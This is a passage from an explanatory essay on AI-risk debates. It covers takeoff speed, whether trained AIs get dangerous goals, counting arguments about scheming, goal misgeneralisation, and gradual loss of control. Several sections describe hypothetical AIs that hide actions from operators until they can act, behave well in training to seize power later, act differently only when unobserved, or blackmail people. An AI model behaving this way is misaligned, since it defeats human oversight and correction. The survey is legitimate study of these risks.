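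A year later someone on LessWrong asked whether anybody had rebutted Christiano and AI Impacts. Bensinger answered that MIRI had not had time for a thorough response. He warned readers not to take this silence as agreement and said other researchers should not wait for MIRI before working on the question. Another user suggested an older comment thread, but a reader who went through it found mostly clarifications, disputes over terms and unsupported intuitions.

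The most interesting answer in the thread came from a reader who did not claim to be a committed believer in fast takeoff. He imagined uploading his 12-year-old self, making copies and giving them a thousand subjective years to read the whole internet. He doubted that they would produce anything new and useful. He thought copies of his 19-year-old self might, because at that age he could tell good information from bad and plan what to learn next. He found it at least plausible that this ability arrives suddenly. If it does, an AI slightly below the threshold would be much less useful than one slightly above it, which contradicts Christiano's second premise. The reader called this highly speculative, and a thought experiment about people can't establish where such a threshold lies for a machine, but he described a mechanism, which the other participants seldom did.

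He also said that developers finish a new leading system only occasionally. If ability rises steeply enough with computing power and better algorithms, two months of progress along a smooth curve could give one project a decisive lead.

Christiano asked for a standard example of a key insight that suddenly made a hard problem easy. A reading group offered matrix multiplication, saying that four successive ideas had cut a calculation from a decade to a second. Someone replied that Strassen's algorithm, a famous shortcut for multiplying matrices, is slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size, including any that people could multiply in the 1970s. If that is right, the example supports Christiano, because the idea helped only slightly and only decades later.

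### Could a simple change have given chimpanzees culture?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined the chimpanzee argument more closely than MIRI had, and was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little attention. He replaced "doing science" with "accumulating culture" in the argument, because most intellectual work builds on what other people already know. In this version, Christiano's answer depends on two claims. The first is that some simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of 50 per cent and the second 30 per cent.

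He considered three explanations of why chimpanzees lack culture:

- Culture may be of little use until an animal has other abilities (40 per cent). If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through 1/(1 − p) learners on average. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the length of the chain from 10 to 20, so a small gain in memory or attention could suddenly make culture much more valuable.
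- Evolution may have missed an opportunity (45 per cent), as Christiano supposes. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker, so an individual with slightly better language gains little. Ngo noted, however, that other kinds of altruism have overcome such obstacles.
- Cultural skills may be too complex to evolve without other abilities in place first (15 per cent). Human infants learn language with remarkable ease, and this may depend on a long history of selection for general intelligence.

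The first and third explanations favour a fast takeoff, because they imply that ability can jump even when a process selects for it all along. A commenter objected to the copying calculation, arguing that some skills are much easier to teach than others, so each skill might cross its threshold at a different time and culture as a whole would grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the calculation only supported an intuition.

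Ngo had doubts about the other claim because people can overlook a useful idea for years, as AI researchers did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Computers keep getting faster in the meantime, so the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. He also pointed out that developers choose only the target for training, and if they choose a poor one, training may miss useful abilities, much as evolution did. AI Impacts had found that large jumps were rare in other technologies, but he thought AI differed too much from them for this to settle the matter.

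Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Ngo had misread the argument. According to Shah, Christiano's point was that evolution selected for something else, not that evolution was stupid. Shah compared evolution to a physics student who needs some abstract algebra and quickly learns it. The student's algebra improves abruptly only because he had been studying physics until then. Even if people were as bad at searching as evolution, Shah would expect a gradual takeoff as long as they kept judging their AIs by usefulness. Ngo thought the two descriptions were equivalent, since culture eventually helps animals reproduce and evolution still failed to find it.

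Shah and Ngo found a precise disagreement in a thought experiment where somebody breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did, and Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

Another reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two claims, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15 per cent chance that both hold. Christiano's answer should therefore fail with a probability of 85 per cent, so the reader asked why Ngo had moved only a little towards fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he had followed one branch of the dispute several levels down, and at each level he became less sure that he was still arguing about the right thing. This is reasonable, because refuting Christiano's answer about chimpanzees would restore only one piece of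 evidence for a fast takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's full reply in 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky worked through the essay *Takeoff speeds* section by section in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him that evening. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader's summary, traces the whole dispute back to that essay and gives a central place to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

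Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to answering each other on human evolution. Yudkowsky granted that progress in AI should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, since developers aim for general ability and evolution did not. But he argued that natural selection added fairly few genes to an ape and produced an animal that could master countless new subjects. So there are designs in which a small addition brings a very wide gain, and developers might come across one whatever they are aiming for. Both accept that a small change had an enormous effect, but they disagree about whether people who wanted useful machines would find weaker forms of the same change years earlier. More evidence about chimpanzees is unlikely to settle that. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a later essay, makes the separate objection that AI research has no untapped reserve of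 resources as large as the one that human culture drew on.

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was to the second premise of Christiano's main argument. He said that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology often has less than a tenth of the effect. Nobody ran a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical, but that had no practical use. Christiano answered that his claim was about ability, and that he had no strong view about what share of the technology a precursor would contain. If the final system can foom in a day, he argued, then a system built years earlier could foom in a month, and would have done so first. This answers the objection only if ability itself grows smoothly, which Yudkowsky denied.

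Much of the exchange then consisted of competing historical analogies. Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin, the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo for sudden change, while Christiano cited chess engines, ships, computers and world output for gradual change. Rationalists call this "reference class tennis", and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* parodies it by arguing that AI must be slow because it has a hard case, like a turtle. Yudkowsky had concluded in 2013 that the analogies contradict one another and that people should reason about the underlying process instead.

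One of his counterexamples, which does not rely on analogy, is an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 per cent of what it does. It does not act against them yet, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it acts, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability to hide grew continuously. Christiano did not respond to this in the chat, and his essay does not rule it out. The example assumes an AI that already has bad goals and plans ahead, so it depends on the goals claim.

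Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about where breakthroughs come from. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress anyway. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI is near, so that nobody could leap ahead for so little money. Yudkowsky replied that the dangerous prototype might come from a part of the field that few people were funding, just as most spending on transport had little to do with the Wright brothers. He accused Christiano of assuming that everyone already knows the best route to AGI. He allowed that the strongest systems might come from the most heavily funded kind of research, but thought everybody would die in that case too. A commenter made the related point, about startups, that whether a field looks crowded depends on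 where one draws its boundary. This disagreement is among the easiest in the chat to check, because people can see which kind of research produces the strongest systems and how well funded it is.

Yudkowsky and Christiano modeled self-improvement differently. Yudkowsky again used the example of a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, separates a fizzle from a runaway reaction. Mediocre self-improvement, likewise, might come only a month or an hour before the explosive kind. Christiano suggested that after AI makes the whole research field twice as productive, the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the entire series takes 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. Christiano's own forecast is therefore explosive by any ordinary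 standard. He denied only that AI would already be doubling its ability every few seconds when it overtook human researchers. Cultural evolution, he said, overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

Alexander sided with Christiano here. He could not find anything in AI research that corresponds to neutrons going to waste, and without that the reactor's critical point has no obvious counterpart. He observed that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and the professor solves the hardest problems, so there must be levels of ability that are enough for two-thirds of AI research but not all of it. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau and expects a huge cliff just out of sight. There may be one, but the traveler would need specific evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought this kind of reasoning treated smoothness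 as the default. He said that somebody could write a mirror image of Christiano's essay that took fast takeoff as the default and disputed every argument against it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano dealt with the remaining arguments in *Takeoff speeds* more briefly.

| Argument for a fast takeoff | Christiano's answer | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will stumble on AGI as a side effect of other work | People will see AGI coming and invest heavily | He never expected an accident; a project that aims at AGI will end the world, probably with a prototype far ahead of any product |
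| Powerful AI will spread much faster than present AI | AI of middling power will take a middling time to spread | Regulation and institutional inertia cause most of the delay, and a hostile AI won't ask for permission |
| Understanding of the world "clicks" all at once | He did not yet understand the argument | The real claim is that a mind selected for making hand axes turned out able to build spaceships |
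| Output jumps when the last human leaves a process | Humans will contribute only a little by then | Not very relevant to his view, and a bad description of how cars replaced horses |

### World output as a measure

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's test as well as his forecast. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everybody within seconds. He thought regulators and slow institutions would keep most of AI's benefits off the market. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes far longer, and an AI that could build houses would need the same permits as a human builder. Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as industries with plenty of room to grow, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to let AI expand them. But he said this was the point on which the conversation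 had most changed his views. Yudkowsky expected someone to come out of nowhere with a lethal AI, but not with a very profitable one.

If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, Christiano's test could indicate a fast takeoff even though AI had improved quite smoothly. A commenter described another way the test could mislead. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If the price of the first half falls to a tenth of what it was, the same money buys 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as much as before. If the price falls to a ten-thousandth, the money buys twice as much. Between the first case and the second, AI has become a thousand times better at its half of the economy, but measured output has risen by only about 10 per cent.

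The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this test is hard to meet if AGI arrives soon. If AGI arrives in 2030 and world output doubles during 2029, the test requires an earlier doubling over roughly 2025 to 2028. Anyone who expects AGI that soon and sees no such acceleration must conclude that takeoff will probably be fast by this definition. Christiano partly agrees, and told Yudkowsky that if AI had transformed the world beyond recognition by 2025, some of the assumptions behind his forecast would have been wrong. His argument assumes that the industry has had time to grow enormous, so it is weaker if AGI comes before then. Kokotajlo also thought that humanity might lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before growth sped up at all, in which case passing the test would give little reassurance.

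### How readers judged the exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the evening looking for a prediction to bet on. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then perhaps double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't then claim that events had surprised the gradualists, because he hadn't said in advance what he expected. They eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has little to do with takeoff. As Alexander put it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects the same until everyone suddenly dies, so the two futures look alike until then.

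On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the probability that takeoff would be gradual by Christiano's test fell by about 4 points after the debate, to 69 per cent. Alexander declared Christiano the winner in absolute terms, because forecasters still thought a gradual takeoff more likely, and Yudkowsky the winner in direction, because they had become a little less sure of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also reports a survey by Rafael Harth, asking readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The median answer moved from 5 to 7, but only 35 people replied, and they had chosen to read a long post in a series of MIRI conversations. Yudkowsky had also done most of the arguing, while Christiano spent his time in the chat trying to pin down a prediction.

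Some readers on Yudkowsky's side were disappointed in him. One, who placed himself much closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano, had hoped for solid, well-explained rebuttals and found mostly material from the 2008 debate and the 2013 report. He thought Yudkowsky could write a far more convincing book if he put in the effort. Another reader said the exchange had helped him understand Yudkowsky's view much better, but that nobody seemed to have connected the 2013 report with Christiano's essay. Kokotajlo, who put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70 per cent, complained that both sides, like he himself in his own writing, had traded analogies instead of building models of how AI development works.

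A commenter on Kokotajlo's remarks suggested using the historical analogies to compare how thoroughly people had already exploited the opportunities in each field. Christiano's examples come from fields where competitors had left little undone, while Yudkowsky's come from fields where they had overlooked something large. The two could then argue about which kind of field AI research is.

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, did not think it would be good news if Christiano were right about gradual takeoff. He pointed out that in a gradual takeoff, nobody can plan carefully on the assumption that the world will stay roughly the same until the plan is ready. Fairly stupid AI systems might also kill everyone before superintelligence arrives, and anyone who prevented that would still have to deal with the superintelligence.

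## The reply that trained AI systems need not have dangerous goals

Hanson and Christiano argued about how quickly AI would become dangerous. Other critics ask why a very capable AI would want to harm anyone. They think developers might build an AI far more capable than any human, perhaps quite suddenly, and find that it did roughly what they had trained it to do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made such arguments between 2022 and 2024. All of them drew long replies, mostly from other people on LessWrong and its sister sites.

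### Grace's three steps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, first reconstructed the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") as she had met it in countless conversations, and then listed its gaps. Her version has three steps:

- Superhuman AI, meaning AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goal-directedness may acquire more.
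- Goal-directed superhuman AI will probably want outcomes about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals or how to put a chosen goal into a machine. Goals that are useful for a while and deadly later, such as maximising a company's revenue, are easy to find.
- If most of these systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future from humans, either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

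The last step allows for either a rapid or a gradual loss of control, so the argument would still stand if Christiano were right about takeoff. Most of Grace's objections also apply however fast takeoff is. She called them gaps rather than refutations, and said somebody might already have filled some of them in writings she had not read.

### What "goal-directed" means

Grace suspects that the term means one thing in the first step and another in the second. The second step works well for a utility maximiser, an agent that ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such an agent can use almost any resource, whatever it wants. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for a universe of red cubes, but they will conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

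No physical machine is a true utility maximiser, because the necessary calculations are intractable. Grace calls the real things that push towards goals "pseudo-agents". They range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence its owner's culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Humans are somewhere in between. She thinks a lot of useful AI could stay near the thermostat end of this range. A household robot might run on an enormous list of "if X, then Y" rules. It could tidy the house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so, and it would not redesign itself unless its rules led it to.

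Customers might want more than that, since a goal-directed system saves them from having to work out a strategy. But if maximisers cause havoc whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users would also suffer from it on a smaller scale, and would have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

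Defenders of the argument also rely on "coherence arguments", according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to remove the inconsistency. Grace doubts that attempts to remove it always work. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She concedes that such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but argues that someone would have to measure how strong the pressure towards coherence is and how much coherence a disaster requires.

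One reader answered her list point by point on LessWrong. The reader accepted that the first AGIs might be pseudo-agents, but worried about AIs that became superintelligent by rewriting themselves. Such an AI would keep changing itself until it saw nothing left to fix. It would then look coherent to itself and therefore also to humans, who would be less able to find the remaining flaws. But the reader thought commercial pressure might keep AI from becoming much more agentic in an economy where many pseudo-agents build newer ones and buyers care about trust and reliability. The reader thought this more likely in a slow takeoff.

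That exception makes the claim about goals depend partly on speed again. Grace's critic needs a rapid chain of self-modifications to turn a harmless pseudo-agent into a maximiser. Without one, someone has to explain why developers would build the maximiser themselves. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that competition would lead them to, because an AI told to behave as the best possible investor will make more money than one told to behave like a human investor. This is plausible for investment, where performance is easy to measure and the client bears few of the side effects.

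### How different an AI's values could safely be

The next gap in the argument is how far an AI's values can differ from human values before they become dangerous. People disagree about values, and would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A future run by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. Incentives can keep agents with a wider range of values in line, as they do with most of the nastier humans. Grace concludes that the argument has to show that developers will miss by more than is safe, not just that they can't align an AI perfectly, and nobody knows how large a miss would be safe.

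Grace expects training to produce values quite close to the intended ones, unless it produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have them, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component can ruin the result. An AI that valued everything people value except novelty, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks terribly wrong without a nose, yet programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She compared leaving novelty out of a list of human values written from memory to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. She guessed that writing values down had seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky made his argument, and that people had kept his conclusion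 without adjusting it for deep learning.

Her LessWrong critic thought the comparison left out what makes a superintelligence dangerous. A face generator produces something typical of its training data. A superintelligence with a goal searches through possible actions for the one with the best result, and a strong search tends to lead far from anything in the training data. The right comparison would be an AI that tried a vast number of prompts on an image generator and kept the image it rated highest. If its ratings were slightly wrong, it might end up with an image no human would want to look at.

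The two of them are measuring different errors. Suppose an AI judges possible futures as humans would, except for one in a million, which it rates far too highly. If it picks any future it considers good, humans will almost certainly consider that future good too. If it picks the future it rates highest, it will pick one of its mistakes. Grace's evidence from faces concerns the first kind of choice, and her argument about pseudo-agents is a reason to expect AIs to keep choosing that way. So if she is wrong about pseudo-agents, her argument about distance also becomes much weaker. Another commenter observed that it is easy to see whether a program has learned faces and much harder to see whether it has learned values. People's values are not directly visible, and an AI that infers them from behaviour will also pick up people's errors and accidents.

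Grace had two further reasons to doubt that imperfect goals would lead to a takeover. First, an AI that cares only about the near future has little use for one, just as a player who wants to win the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. Second, seizing the universe is a very laborious way to get most things. Grace said that she wanted some good romance, and that controlling the universe would probably help, but that it made no sense to start there. Her critic answered that short-term goals might turn into long-term ones as an AI modified itself, and that even if most AIs had no interest in the distant future, a single sufficiently powerful exception could try to take over.

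### Whether superhuman intelligence would be enough

Grace also disputes the overpowering claim by objecting to the idea that humans rule the world because each of them is clever. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people discovered, recorded and built, and to the markets and communications that let him use it. An AI that was merely cleverer than Bob would still need access to all this. It might get the knowledge from the internet, but people could deny it property, legal rights and pay. If its owners collected the income from its work, it would have no wealth to start a bid for power.

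She thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent decisive weapons are comparing one mind with a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann taking part. The total amount of AI thinking matters more than how clever the best system is. A group of AIs slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while one as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

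Grace also looked for signs that greater intelligence usually wins, and found few. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She used chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide, which answers the possible objection that people are too similar for comparisons between them to tell us much about superintelligence. The gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, and by rough estimates the gap between amateur play and random moves is between 400 and 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

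The people an AI has to outperform may have AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own. If these tools keep up with independent AI, its advantage will be small, and employers may choose the human with the tool because they can't verify the independent AI's goals. A commenter replied that if AI is better than a human, two AIs working together will beat a human working with an AI, especially since machines communicate faster. The LessWrong critic thought that keeping AIs subordinate would require harsh laws enforced everywhere, because an AI without rights could still persuade, pay or blackmail a human to act for it, and people could make a lot of money by cooperating.

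Grace also argued that nothing has ever destroyed the world, so a claim that something soon will needs good evidence. A commenter answered that small teams could probably already release several deadly pandemics and crop diseases at once. On this view, the world has survived mainly because almost nobody competent has tried to destroy it, so its survival is little evidence of how hard that would be. This reply gives no reason to think an AI would try, but it is a good answer to Grace's argument from history.

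Grace's last objection is a parody that substitutes corporations for AIs. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. The same three steps imply that corporations should have taken the future away from humanity. One could reply that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace accepts that such differences may matter but wants the original argument to mention them. Yudkowsky would presumably give the second reply, since he had already denied that a thousand cooperating scientists add up to one much better mind. The case for catastrophe would then depend on a single mind being able to do things that an organisation can't, which Grace doubts. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but does not see how anyone could find extinction overwhelmingly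 likely.

### Pope's account of the human jump

Grace said little about the evidence from human evolution, which is the main historical support for Soares's sharp left turn, except to doubt that it implied rapid progress. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from that evidence. The essay later won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

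Pope's explanation starts with the difference in speed between learning and evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but for most of history almost everything they learned was lost when they died. Natural selection changes genes only slightly from one generation to the next. Pope estimates that a brain that adjusts itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

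Culture let humans teach their children some of what they had learned, so it was no longer all lost. Pope supposes that only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived. That is still more than 100,000 adjustments for each one that evolution made, so human abilities could suddenly grow about 100,000 times as fast as before. Individual brains had probably been improving at a steady rate for a long time, but this made little difference until people could pass on what they learned. The sudden growth therefore did not require an abrupt improvement in individual brains.

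AI developers have no comparable waste to end. To create it, they would have to spend nearly all their computing on billions of steps of learning inside short-lived systems, then delete those systems and keep only a small change to the design of the next batch. Instead, they put most of their computing into one large training run. Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computing to tune the design of GPT-4 as it did for the final run, let alone orders of magnitude more. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but each model also uses several times as much computing as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering that effort would hardly produce a jump.

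Pope applies similar reasoning to goals, objecting to Yudkowsky's example of contraception. He argues that a person born today learns from modern life from the beginning, so ancient and modern humans are more like two systems trained on different data than one finished system that went wrong in a new environment. A developer can also correct a system that is learning the wrong thing, which evolution never did for people.

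He still thought a fast takeoff was possible. AIs might speed up AI research, or they might gather new training data for themselves, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expected both processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and to allow time for experiments along the way. To show that better AI need not break alignment, he listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and said he did not expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations. He hadn't tested the combinations and urged others to test them. He was more worried about AIs that choose their own data, because a model gets its values mostly from data, and a long series of such choices could lead to values that humans would not accept.

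### Replies about evidence and animal culture

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on LessWrong and elsewhere, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asked readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop at a steady pace and that people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that anyone who observed that history would surely worry less about AI, so the history that did happen must be a reason to worry more.

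Pope answered in the comments that how far an observation should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each competing explanation. If evolution was so wasteful that a human jump was certain with or without a general tendency of minds to jump, then the jump is no evidence of that tendency. Pope thinks this was roughly the situation, and that Mowshowitz's alternative history is close to impossible. If a jump was certain with the tendency but only 50% likely without it, observing one should double the odds that the tendency exists. So if there is some doubt about Pope's explanation, Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides evidence, though it may be quite weak.

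Mowshowitz also thought that Pope's two routes to fast takeoff looked very much like culture. AIs that improve other AIs resemble humans who work out better ways to teach, and AIs that seek out data resemble parents who choose what their children learn. If these processes led to superintelligence within a few years, he would count that as a sharp left turn. Pope responded that a sharp left turn requires both a fast takeoff and a failure of existing alignment. Mowshowitz expects that failure because he believes every known alignment method will break once an AI becomes capable enough. He regards success with weaker models as only slight evidence against this, and says that anyone who treats tests on present systems as a guide to future ones is assuming what they need to prove.

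Another critic disputed Pope's biology, arguing that animals do not lose everything they learn when they die. They teach their young, who also imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one, which the critic took as a sign of a substantial capacity to learn by imitation. If animals could already pass on what they learned, Pope needs another explanation for the sudden gain. The critic suggested that culture became a second evolutionary process, which produced discoveries like fire and symbolic language. To illustrate, the critic imagined a magic spell, exactly 128 bits long, that made any human ancestor who could repeat it 50 per cent fitter. A species could have been able to transmit the spell long before anyone found it, and leapt ahead only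 when someone did.

A commenter defended Pope on this point, arguing that imitation transmits how to do something but not why it works. A young beaver that inherits a dam doesn't design a better one. Pope could say that animals fail to build on what earlier generations learned, and most of his argument would still hold. A reader of the original essay separately objected that farming and complex societies brought another enormous acceleration long after people had culture. Pope's account explains why culture helped, but not why its effects came in such uneven bursts.

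The critic of Pope's biology also pointed out that if a user explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model would retain nothing of it. In this respect, language models of the time discarded what they had learned, much like Pope's animals. An AI that could keep and combine the lessons of millions of conversations might therefore improve abruptly. That depends on how much those lessons would add to what the model had already learned in training, and neither side had an estimate of that.

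### Counting the goals an AI might have

Another common argument for dangerous goals doesn't depend on evolution. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out in a report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to this argument, only a fairly narrow set of goals would make an honest AI behave as its trainers want. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal later. There are thus "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

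In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied the counting argument, saying that if it worked, neural networks should merely memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers after training on only 992 questions. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to assign answers to questions has about 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 questions right give wrong answers to nearly all the others, yet networks learn to add.

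Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can learn solutions that fit their training data but fail on new examples, by deliberately rewarding them for such failures. In one test, the resulting networks scored nearly perfectly on their training data but below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on new data, although it passed close to many of the bad solutions. It therefore doesn't choose at random among all the solutions that fit the training data.

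Belrose and Pope objected to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should consider all of them equally likely. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and it can even give every event a probability of one half, because the event either happens or doesn't. They also doubted that an AI has a separate place for a goal, which training fills with the right or wrong content. They preferred to treat goals as descriptions of patterns of behaviour, which an AI learns from its data. Scheming would also require an AI to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody was watching, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. They put the probability that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

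Several people replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler possibilities. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn addition. One commenter argued that a weighted count still predicts bad goals, because a description of an AI that leaves its goal blank, to be filled in at random, is shorter than one that names helpfulness as the goal. The commenter added that training data can't rule out a clever schemer, since it would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. This commenter was assuming an AI that could already plan and deceive. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether training would make an AI use those abilities against its developers.

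Carlsmith agreed that his preferred version of the argument was not rigorous, but thought the parody proved less than it seemed to. He compared training to a man named Bob, who has gone out to eat in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses, we would have been wrong to guess the cinema, but we have learned nothing about his taste in food. Similarly, the success of networks at addition would make scheming less likely only if it revealed a bias in training that also works against schemers. Carlsmith said he would gladly set counting aside if somebody could show that training has such a bias.

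His reply is persuasive within its limits, but it also shows how little the counting argument contributes. Someone who guesses Chinese food based on the number of restaurants should drop the guess after learning what Bob usually orders. Both sides therefore need to know what training favours in practice. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute.

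### An unintended goal and its correction

One commenter on counting arguments cited an experiment that does bear on what training favours. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and kept running to the right. It had learned a goal that nobody intended, and the researchers could not have detected this from its training scores.

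When the researchers then placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. The commenter found this correction more surprising than the original failure. The AI learned the intended rule, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new games. Belrose and Pope would expect this result. The commenter still thought that superintelligence might kill everyone for other reasons, and objected only to the claim that developers never get what they train for.

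Another commenter considered the experiment nearly irrelevant to scheming, because an AI that plays a simple game does not know it is being trained. The correction also depended on the researchers being able to see the AI's mistake as soon as they moved the coin and knowing what kind of example would fix it. A developer might lack these advantages. If a more capable system understood the test and collected the coin only while it was being watched, moving the coin would not expose the problem, and the extra games would reward the system for continuing to pretend.

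## The view that humanity could lose control gradually, and its critics

A gradual takeoff would give people more time to react, but they could still lose control of the future by the end of it. Christiano himself thought so, and in *What failure looks like* (March 2019), posted a year after *Takeoff speeds*, he described two ways it could happen. In both, developers have failed to build AI systems that really try to do what people intend.

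He called the first "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of crimes. As companies, police forces and governments hand over more of their work to such systems, the measurements would improve while the things they were supposed to track got worse. Investors might try to do good with their profits while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. People could correct the early failures by choosing better measures, but eventually that would become too complicated for them, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

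"Going out with a bang" begins in the same world. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as good behaviour gained them more influence. Their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, or military leaders might find that their automated forces ignored an order. So a gradual takeoff could end in a sudden catastrophe, even if no single AI was ever far ahead of the others.

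### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI planned to take over and each one did roughly what its owner asked. The paper attributes this risk to institutions.

On the view that humanity could lose control gradually, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, and AI could remove it.

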